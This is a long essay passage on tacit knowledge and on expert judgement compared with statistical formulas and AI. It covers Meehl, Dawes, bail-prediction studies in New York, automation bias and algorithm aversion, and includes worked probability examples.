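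Some *metis* is easy to state. In one of Scott's examples, Squanto, a Native American, advised settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This short rule works better than a fixed date because the farmer goes by something that changes with that year's weather. A rule can evidently contain a lot of local knowledge if applying it depends on what the person on the spot observes.

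### What training on examples changes

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the problem that programmers cannot tell a computer how to do many things people find easy, because people know more than they can put into words. Recognising a chair is one of his examples. A program that requires legs, a seat and a back will miss some chairs, but dropping some of those requirements will make it include tables.

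Machine learning removes the need to state the rule. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* describes this as a change from deduction to induction. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 recordings of patients' breathing, each with an experienced nurse's verdict on whether the patient was getting worse. Let $x_i$ be one recording and $y_i$ the verdict on it, which is 1 for "getting worse" and 0 otherwise. The software is a formula $f_\theta$ that turns a recording into a probability, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, or weights. Training searches for weights that make the average error small:

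$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \ln f_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-f_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

If the software gives a probability of 0.3 that a patient is getting worse, and the nurse thought the patient was, that recording adds $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ to the total error. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and the computer shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. If the probability for this patient rises to 0.4, the recording adds only about 0.92. After many such steps, the software may give good verdicts on recordings that were not in the training data, even though the nurse has supplied only thousands of verdicts and no rules.

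What the software learns depends on what the hospital uses for $y$. If it uses the nurse's verdicts, the software learns to imitate her, including her mistakes. If it uses what later happened to the patients, the software can also learn from the cases she got wrong, and it may become more accurate than she is. Either way, the software learns to estimate $y$, and someone still has to decide what to do for the patient.

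The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise a newcomer needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks further research could in principle make both of these explicit. He believes collective tacit knowledge is different, because people pick it up only by living in a society. For example, a martial artist could beat an opponent by hitting him with a baseball bat, but it takes collective knowledge to see that this is not a proper way to win.

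Collins classed driving in traffic as collective tacit knowledge and thought computers would never manage it. In a passage that Cisco's *Tacit Knowledge* quotes, he explains that drivers must adapt their style to circumstances, for example in another country. Dreyfus also thought computers would never drive in traffic, but his reason was that driving depends on skills nobody could set out as explicit instructions.

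Self-driving cars now take passengers through traffic. Lowney asks whether Dreyfus and Collins were wrong and answers "Not really". He thinks they identified important skills but were wrong to treat them as a limit on machines, because people who defend such limits have to keep moving them. This is generous, since their prediction failed. Dreyfus argued that no computer can have a skill that nobody can state, but a computer trained on examples doesn't need the skill to be stated. Collins had a better reason, because local driving habits really are social, but engineers could evidently capture enough of them without a car ever having lived in a society.

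Lowney thinks that neural networks, the layered formulas behind most current AI, resemble Polanyi's account quite closely. The inputs are like clues, which mean little separately but combine into an output. Backpropagation is like the way a martial artist's body corrects a punch over months of practice, until the power comes from the hips. The networks are also hard to put into words, because the workings of the hidden layers between input and output do not correspond neatly to human concepts. Any rules that people write to describe them are therefore incomplete and need more and more exceptions.

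If Lowney is right, a hospital that trains a network on the nurse's verdicts has not made her knowledge explicit. It has gained a second source of good verdicts, but it cannot fully explain how either the nurse or the network reaches them. This complicates the critics' use of Weber, because the procedures he described followed general rules that an official could state and a claimant could challenge. A trained network is calculable, but nobody can read its rule as they would read a regulation.

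The engineer Mike Cooley was already worried that people would become unable to question a computer's output. In *From judgment to calculation* (2007), he notes a saying that the people who make the best use of computers already know roughly what the answer is. A nurse using a trained network may have only their own rough estimate to check its output against.

Lowney does not think that current networks have tacit knowledge in the full sense. They mimic it without "dwelling in" the clues, which roughly means that nothing is meaningful to them and that people supply the meaning of both the input and the output. The Polanyi Society's *Tempering the AI Revolution* (2026) asks him, among other things, whether the human user provides what the machine lacks. That may describe how people use these systems well. But Lowney gives no test for "dwelling in" clues, so we cannot use the idea to predict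 which tasks machines will fail at, and after what happened with driving it would be unwise to guess.

### What AI can and cannot do in late 2026

AI systems now do many things that once seemed to require an expert's tacit knowledge, such as drafting legal documents, helping doctors with diagnosis, writing large programs and settling open problems in mathematics. They can also learn in new situations, which ARC-AGI-3 tests with unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model worked out how each game behaved and wrote this down as logical rules in its own shorthand. So a system that nobody programmed with rules can write its own rules that people can read.

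In these games, the player finds out fairly quickly whether a theory is right. The evidence is more mixed on tasks where instructions leave something open. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model is better than earlier ones at "making the right call" in such cases. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems yet often fails to work out what the user wanted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

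*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement more directly, using choices about which research is worth doing. A model generated 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten experienced researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. AI models had to say which proposal the researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 60% right, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Most of the models scored between 40% and 60%, the usual range for random guessing on 92 pairs.

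Some of the failures look like what critics of rules would expect. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models still gave that question too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Some models also changed their estimates considerably when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

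But the experts did not perform especially well either. Before discussion they agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and the 77% figure is further limited to pairs with a large gap in scores. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about how a technique would work out, or different views of how much novelty and importance should count.

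The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, avoided this by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly at that too, but its creators suspected that citations were a poor measure of good research. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each *TASTE* proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The *TASTE* results are reasonable evidence that the models available in August 2026 were bad at predicting experts' preferences between research proposals, but much weaker evidence that machines cannot make this kind of judgement.

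### Objections that better models might not answer

Predictions about what machines cannot do have a poor record, so the critique is stronger where it would hold even for a very capable machine. Brian Cantwell Smith attempts such an argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He contrasts the reckoning that computers do with judgement, which he describes as thinking that is "reliable, just, and committed". Someone who judges treats her beliefs as answerable to the world and cares whether they are true. Smith thinks present systems process representations without caring about what they represent. He proposes putting special marks around words like "recognition" and "decision-making" when they refer to computers, a convention that Moser and colleagues adopt.

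This commitment sometimes clearly changes what a judge does. A committed screener who suspects that a score rests on the record of a father with no contact with the child will stop and check, because she is trying to find out about the child, not just complete the form. If that is what Smith means, engineers could try to build systems that check their representations against the world, and his argument becomes another prediction that might turn out wrong. If he means that even a machine that always checks when it should is missing something, showing that the machine is accurate would not refute him, but he would have to explain why the missing thing matters to the family. The most plausible answer is that somebody should be answerable for the decision, which is also where Weizenbaum's objection ended up.

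By Smith's standard, many human decisions do not count as judgement either. An official who stamps forms without caring whether they are true is only reckoning, and replacing him with software would remove no judgement from the office.

Some philosophers deny that calculation can replace judgement at all. The number 16 from the hotline's software indicates a family's need for a visit only because people built the software for that purpose and read its output that way. They also chose what it would predict and which records it would use. On this view, an office that seems to have replaced judgement with calculation still relies on judgements that people made earlier and that the calculation cannot reconsider.

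This seems correct, and it improves on the careless claim that judgement disappears. But it should not reassure anyone who thinks individual cases deserve attention. The designers made their judgements once, for every family, before they knew about any of them, and Aristotle's point was that such judgements sometimes need correcting when a case arises. A better complaint would be that judgement has moved to people who never see the case. That claim is also easier to investigate, because one can ask who made each choice and whether anyone can later revise it.

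In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can form a theory that goes against the available data and then look for new data to test it. Around 1900, for example, past failures gave little reason to expect powered flight. The Wright brothers believed it was possible anyway, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each.

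Felin and Holweg's claim is no longer true of all AI. A model that settles an open mathematical problem has produced something that was not in its training data, and a model that learns an unfamiliar game by trying things out is testing theories. They are still right about a fixed risk score, which cannot form the hypothesis that a family's situation has changed in some unprecedented way and then check it. Their example also leaves out the many inventors who ignored the evidence and were wrong. It is hard to tell which theories that conflict with the data are worth trying, and *TASTE* suggests that experts often disagree about that too.

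The most practical objection concerns facts that nobody recorded. Take a group of families who look identical in the county's files. In 10% of them an adult who is in no record has recently moved in, and the risk of serious harm is 40%. In the other 90% the risk is 10%. The best possible model of the files will give every family the same estimate:

$$0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 13\%.$$

This estimate is right on average, and an audit would find nothing wrong with it. But anyone who knew about the new adult would estimate 40% for some of these families and 10% for the rest. More training on the same files cannot help any model tell the two groups apart. This is the part of Hayek's argument that still holds when communication is fast.

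An office could record more by adding a question about visitors to the form, or by having software analyse the call itself, though that would reduce callers' privacy. But some facts emerge only when somebody asks the right question at the right moment. In the earlier example, the screener had a silence to interpret only because she asked the caller about the cousin on the sofa. A risk score cannot ask such a question, but a general-purpose language model on the telephone could. The objection therefore applies more to deciding from existing files, whether a machine or a clerk does it, than to using machines.

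Private information also helps only if people give it the right weight. The family's true risk is 40%, so a screener who hears about the cousin and treats harm as certain is further off than the model, which had no data on him.

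## How good is human judgement compared with a formula?

In studies since the 1920s, experts have rarely predicted events more accurately than a formula, though critics of automation tend to assume that experienced people judge cases well. Researchers had experts and a formula predict the same events, then counted how often each was right.

### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would break the terms of their parole. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Burgess picked 21 factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and gave one point for each favourable answer. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, the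 first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, compared with 86% for the formula. When they expected a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%, the same as the formula. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula gave a prediction for everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical" for an expert's informal judgement and "statistical" for a calculation from the rates in past cases. He compared the two only on questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and thought experts indispensable for open-ended questions. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

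In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 of them and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no real difference. Recht also summarises a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in which statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the rest were about even. Because the two so often perform about equally, an organisation switching to a formula on this evidence could count on saving its experts' time, but not on better predictions.

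### Why crude formulas do well

The formulas did not have to be good to beat people. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared people's predictions with those of several kinds of weighted sum. The table gives the correlation between predictions and results in four of his examples, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| What people predicted | People | Model of each person | Random weights | Equal weights |
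|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (predictions made in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (predictions made in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A researcher builds a "model of each person" by working out from their past predictions how much weight they usually give each factor. The model then applies those weights to every case. Although it is based only on the person's own predictions, it is usually more accurate than they are. In the personality-test study, 26 of 29 clinical psychologists were less accurate than their own models.

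Inconsistency explains how this can happen. Let $M$ be the rating that a person's usual weights would give, $e$ the variation around it caused by things like mood and tiredness, and $Y$ the outcome. If $e$ is unrelated to $M$ and $Y$, then

$$\text{corr}(M+e,\,Y)=\text{corr}(M,\,Y)\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{var}(M)}{\text{var}(M)+\text{var}(e)}}.$$

Suppose a person's usual weights would give ratings that correlate 0.40 with the outcome, but half the variance in the actual ratings is random. The actual ratings then correlate only $0.40\times\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.28$ with the outcome. A model that applies the person's usual weights without the random variation has a correlation of 0.40.

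Dawes and a colleague chose weights at random, making sure only that each factor counted in the right direction. On average, these formulas did about as well as the models of people. Changing the weights often makes little difference to the result. If two factors are unrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates 0.80 with a score that counts the second double. So most of a formula's advantage comes from applying any sensible weights the same way every time.

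Somebody has to choose the factors a formula uses and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and Dawes thought people were good at this. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did. The doctors could recognise the features that mattered, which is a large part of what critics of formulas mean by practical judgement, but they could not combine them accurately into an overall rating.

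People also disagree with one another, and Kahneman popularised the name "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Poggio (2023), in *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To Incarcerate*, describes a report by decarceration advocates that identified 14 New York City judges who were more likely than their peers to jail defendants awaiting trial. By the report's estimate, these judges' decisions over two and a half years put an extra 580 people in jail. Unless those judges got riskier defendants, some people's freedom depended on which judge they got. A formula removes this variation, but it repeats any mistake it contains in every case.

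### Broken legs

Most of the people in Dawes's table saw only the scores that went into the formula, so they had no chance to notice anything else. In Meehl's best-known example, someone does know something else. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday should ignore that figure.

Meehl accepted this, but he thought people see such exceptions far too often. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost always keeps a person at home. The things that lead a clinician to treat a case as an exception, such as a patient's manner or a theory about their childhood, are seldom easy to verify and seldom predict the outcome so reliably. People also remember the exceptions they spotted correctly better than the ones they imagined.

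An informative cue can make predictions worse if someone treats it as decisive. Suppose Glotz looks tired on 20 Fridays out of 100 and goes to the cinema on 14 of those, compared with 76 of the other 80. Tiredness makes him less likely to go, but he still usually goes. Someone who always predicts that he will go is wrong 10 times in 100. Someone who predicts that he will stay at home whenever he looks tired is wrong 18 times, because they correct 6 mistakes and add 14. The cousin on the sofa is probably like the tiredness, which is informative but not decisive, rather than like the broken leg.

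Meehl proposed recording how often clinicians are right when they claim an exception to the table, and ignoring them if they do worse than the table. That was why he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word". His proposal is fair to people who are good at spotting exceptions, but few offices keep such records.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman became known for studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions seemed to work. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint article, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A person's confidence in an intuition is not good evidence that either condition is met.

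Nurses in neonatal intensive care often meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they found that the nurses were using cues that were not yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Fire commanders also work with valid cues, because a building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and they soon find out whether they were right. Klein found that commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they foresaw a problem. But researchers in Klein's tradition mostly compare experts with their peers. Their studies show that experienced people do better than novices, but a formula might do better still.

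Kahneman and Klein's article lists court judges, college admissions officers and psychiatrists among the professionals who perform poorly despite experience. Collins notes in *Expertise* that judges get no rapid feedback on parole decisions. Bail decisions allow a little more feedback, because a judge could learn that a released defendant failed to return, but nobody can tell the judge whether a jailed defendant would have returned.

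A child's next two years may not be regular enough to meet the first condition, and hotline screeners did not meet the second because they never learned what became of the families they assessed. A screener can still be good at noticing when a caller is evasive, because people practise this in ordinary life. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of skilled and unskilled judgement in one person "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. Nurses, for instance, are on the lists of both good and poor performers, depending on the task.

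Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the infection.

Meehl's contests between clinicians and formulas mostly concerned noisy situations, where formulas do better because they detect weak cues and use them consistently. Kahneman and Klein know of no clear case in which clinicians missed a strong cue that the formula had found, and they do not conclude from the contests that experts are inept.

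### Bail decisions in New York

New York City's judges decide whether to release defendants before trial by predicting whether the defendants will fail to appear in court, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. Unlike the people in most of Dawes's examples, the judges have information that the formula lacks, including what they learn from seeing the defendant.

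In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model on some of the cases to predict from the charge, criminal record and age whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, and tested it on others. In their simulation, jailing the defendants the model ranked riskiest would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7%, compared with the judges' decisions, without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

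Researchers see outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released, a difficulty they call the selective-labels problem. If a judge jailed a young man because he threatened a witness in the corridor, he may look harmless in the files, and the model will then wrongly classify him as safe to release.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by relying on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and cases are assigned to them more or less at random. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and use the model to pick 10 of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. This avoids having to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. The model did better than the stricter judges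 in comparisons like this.

The method can test only which additional people to jail. The headline figures also involve freeing people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on estimates from released defendants with similar records. If judges often jailed people for good reasons that were not in the files, the real gains would be smaller. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods for the same problem, which their inventors have tried on criminal justice data.

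Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges, as Dawes's psychologists had done, and it too made better decisions than the real judges. They concluded that the judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained from their private information. This is the most damaging result for the critique, because these judges had a chance to spot "broken legs", the unusual facts that a formula leaves out.

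In later work, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that "at least 20%" of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The other judges' decisions may be consistent with good predictions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants in the city to judges treating people of equal risk differently.

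### Online workers and COMPAS

Formulas looked less impressive in another well-known comparison. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and American courts have consulted it for over a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online workers short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. The workers averaged about 62% accuracy, COMPAS reached 65%, and a majority vote of the workers reached 67%. As Dawes would have expected, a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

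In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on the three other datasets they tried. Dressel and Farid had told the workers after each answer whether it was right, and the algorithms' lead was especially large when Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more facts about each defendant. Judges have long files and little feedback, so Lin and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to courts than the original experiment.

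All of these accuracy figures come from older software, whose inputs were numbers and ticked boxes. In 1986 Meehl noted that computers could barely recognise printed characters, but Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records. A current model might detect some of what only clinicians used to notice. But formulas also go out of date, and Recht notes that hospitals may leave a risk score unchanged for decades even though it stops working well within a few years.

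### What the contests score

Recht argues that anyone who agrees to score predictions by their average has almost chosen the winner already. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of families with identical files later come to harm, and that a predictor gives each of them a probability $p$. One common score is the squared error, which averages

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2.$$

This is smallest when $p=q$, so the best prediction for each family is the rate for its group, which a formula can calculate accurately by counting.

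The proof assumes that the person and the formula have the same facts. In the earlier example, the formula used only the files and estimated every family's risk at 13%. Someone who knew which families had a new adult at home could estimate 40% for those and 10% for the rest. That person's average squared error would be 0.105, compared with 0.113 for the formula. People who use private information well can therefore beat the formula on the actuary's own measure, so the fact that they rarely have is evidence about how good their judgement is.

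Critics have a stronger case when they object to the choice of outcome used to compare judges with formulas. A judge may care about a defendant's job or children as well as whether the defendant will appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues checked that the formula's gains extended to violent crime and did not require larger racial disparities, but they could not score everything a judge might reasonably care about. Even reoffending is hard to measure. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* counts convictions rather than arrests because the police arrest some people wrongly, but this leaves out undetected crimes. *Judging facts, judging norms* also questions whether a factual prediction is the right support for a normative judgement about bail or sentencing.

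Dawes replied to a version of this objection, that experts would win if the contest used some deeper, longer-term outcome, by saying that its proponents had failed to produce an example in 25 years. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks experts are better forecasters than the contests suggest, but it doesn't address the view that deciding involves more than forecasting.

Dawes thought formulas could help with that part too. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and the two sides argued about particular bullets without separating what a bullet should do from how each one performed. Two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and the main concerns were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three things. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers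 used equal ones, and the city council accepted the result. It helped that the winning bullet was better than the old one on all three counts. If the choice had been between stopping more attackers and injuring fewer people, the two sides would have argued about the equal weights too.

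## Do people defer to algorithmic advice in experiments?

Most studies comparing experts with formulas tested them separately. At work, a screener, judge or doctor usually sees the software's recommendation before deciding, so its accuracy matters only to the extent that people act on it. Psychologists have studied this in experiments for decades. Some participants followed advice that their own instruments contradicted, and others rejected a model just after seeing it outperform them.

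### Measuring reliance on advice

In many experiments, participants make an estimate, see some advice and then give a final estimate. Weight of advice is the distance they move towards the advice, divided by the distance they could have moved:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

If someone's first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and their final estimate is 50, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

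The best weight to give advice depends on who gives it. Two equally good, independent estimates are usually most accurate when averaged, which means moving halfway towards the advice, a weight of 0.5. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, which makes their estimates less accurate.

In yes-or-no decisions, people can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and how often they agree with the advice does not show which error they are making. If a system is right in 80% of cases and a person agrees with it in 80%, the person's accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if they overrode only correct advice, to 100%, if they overrode only incorrect advice.

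Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $v$ the share of cases a person overrides and $r$ the share of those overridden cases in which the system was right. Overriding a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision and overriding a right one removes one, so

$$\text{final accuracy}=a+v(1-r)-vr=a+v(1-2r).$$

Overrides improve accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a system is 80% accurate and a person overrides it in 20 cases out of 100. If the system was right in 12 of those 20, the person corrects 8 mistakes and adds 12, so accuracy falls to 76%. If it was right in 8, accuracy rises to 84%. This is also why treating Professor Glotz's tiredness like a broken leg made predictions worse.

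If someone picked the 20 cases at random, the system would usually be right in 80% of them, and overriding it would lower accuracy to 68%. So a person whose overrides lower accuracy may still be quite good at sensing which cases are doubtful, but not good enough to beat the system on them. This is harder when the system is more accurate.

The formula weights both kinds of mistake equally, so it does not suit a screener who thinks missing a child in danger is much worse than making a needless visit.

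### Following a machine that is wrong

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the computer handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

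In *Automation*, Skitka reports that students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although a glance at the gauges or map would have revealed the errors.

Yet the students with the computer did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events compared with 83.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If students had kept responding in the same way, the computer would have improved their overall results until it was wrong about a fifth of the time. The experiment is strong evidence of automation bias, but it also shows that people can make better decisions with a computer's help despite that bias.

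Excessive trust does not explain the errors well. On average, the students estimated that the computer's announcements and instructions were about 82% reliable, when both were 94% reliable. Students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors. In a follow-up experiment, students missed as many events when a co-pilot helped watch the screen as when they worked alone, so adding a second person does not necessarily improve monitoring.

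Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, though they wrote afterwards that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Professionals' statements about checking a machine are evidently a poor guide to whether they check it.

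In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists categorised about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to about 46%. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

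### Rejecting a model after seeing it err

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to use application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

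The model was the better choice in every group, but people who had seen it make predictions were less likely to choose it. Kluver reports, in a review also called *Algorithm Aversion*, that about 60% to 70% of people who had not seen the model's predictions chose it, compared with 20% to 40% of those who had. In five such studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions had seen the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, people who had seen the model do better were still significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

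Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Every study that tested this found that people lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but only one found that they lost confidence in a person after seeing that person's larger errors.

People may reject algorithmic forecasts partly because they expect too much of them. In one study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. They expected to rank about 17 correctly themselves and would have ranked 2. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* summarises later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which suggests that people accept a higher risk of bad forecasts for a better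 chance of excellent ones, and that they expect human forecasters to offer this trade-off. That is somewhat at odds with the earlier studies, in which people often declined to use the model even though they rated it as more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction.

### Preferring advice from an algorithm

To test whether people distrust algorithms or just prefer their own opinions, Logg and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then learned that either an algorithm or the average of other participants had put it at 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first estimate toward the advice when it came from the algorithm, and 30% when it came from other participants. They also moved further toward the algorithm's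 advice when they predicted the popularity of songs (37% compared with 21%) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38% compared with 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result about attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

Logg and colleagues then used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues to ask people who had seen no forecasts whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

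People who prefer algorithmic advice may still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had averaged 314 people's estimates, while the human adviser was one person picked at random from the same 314. To be accurate, participants should have adopted the algorithm's estimate almost completely. On average, they gave it a weight of 0.34, which was higher than the 0.24 they gave the single person's estimate but about a third of what it should have been.

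Logg and colleagues asked 70 professional forecasters who worked in American national security the same four questions as a sample of online workers, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave even less weight to advice, whatever its source, and when it came from an algorithm, they ended up less accurate than the online workers.

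### Giving advice the wrong weight

People can follow too much bad advice and also reject too much good advice. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked more than 500 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Workers who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. They also adjusted their predictions in response to the score in ways that raised the estimated risk for Black defendants relative to White ones. In a second paper that year, Green and Chen added decisions about loans and found that people did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

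Being unable to tell which recommendations are good is more worrying than a general tendency to trust or distrust machines. An office could correct a general tendency by telling staff to follow the score more or less often, but that would not help staff judge which recommendations to follow.

In a 2023 study of what professionals get wrong, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, which is direct evidence that the radiologists benefited from information the AI lacked. The AI's predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, although the system was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

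Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated it as independent evidence when it was partly a second report of what they had already seen. Suppose pneumonia and no pneumonia are equally likely beforehand, and a radiologist who notices a shadow puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%. The AI says 70%. If the two opinions were independent, their odds would multiply:

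$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}=3.5,$$

which is a probability of about 78%. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, the agreement adds little, and 78% is too high. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI advice.

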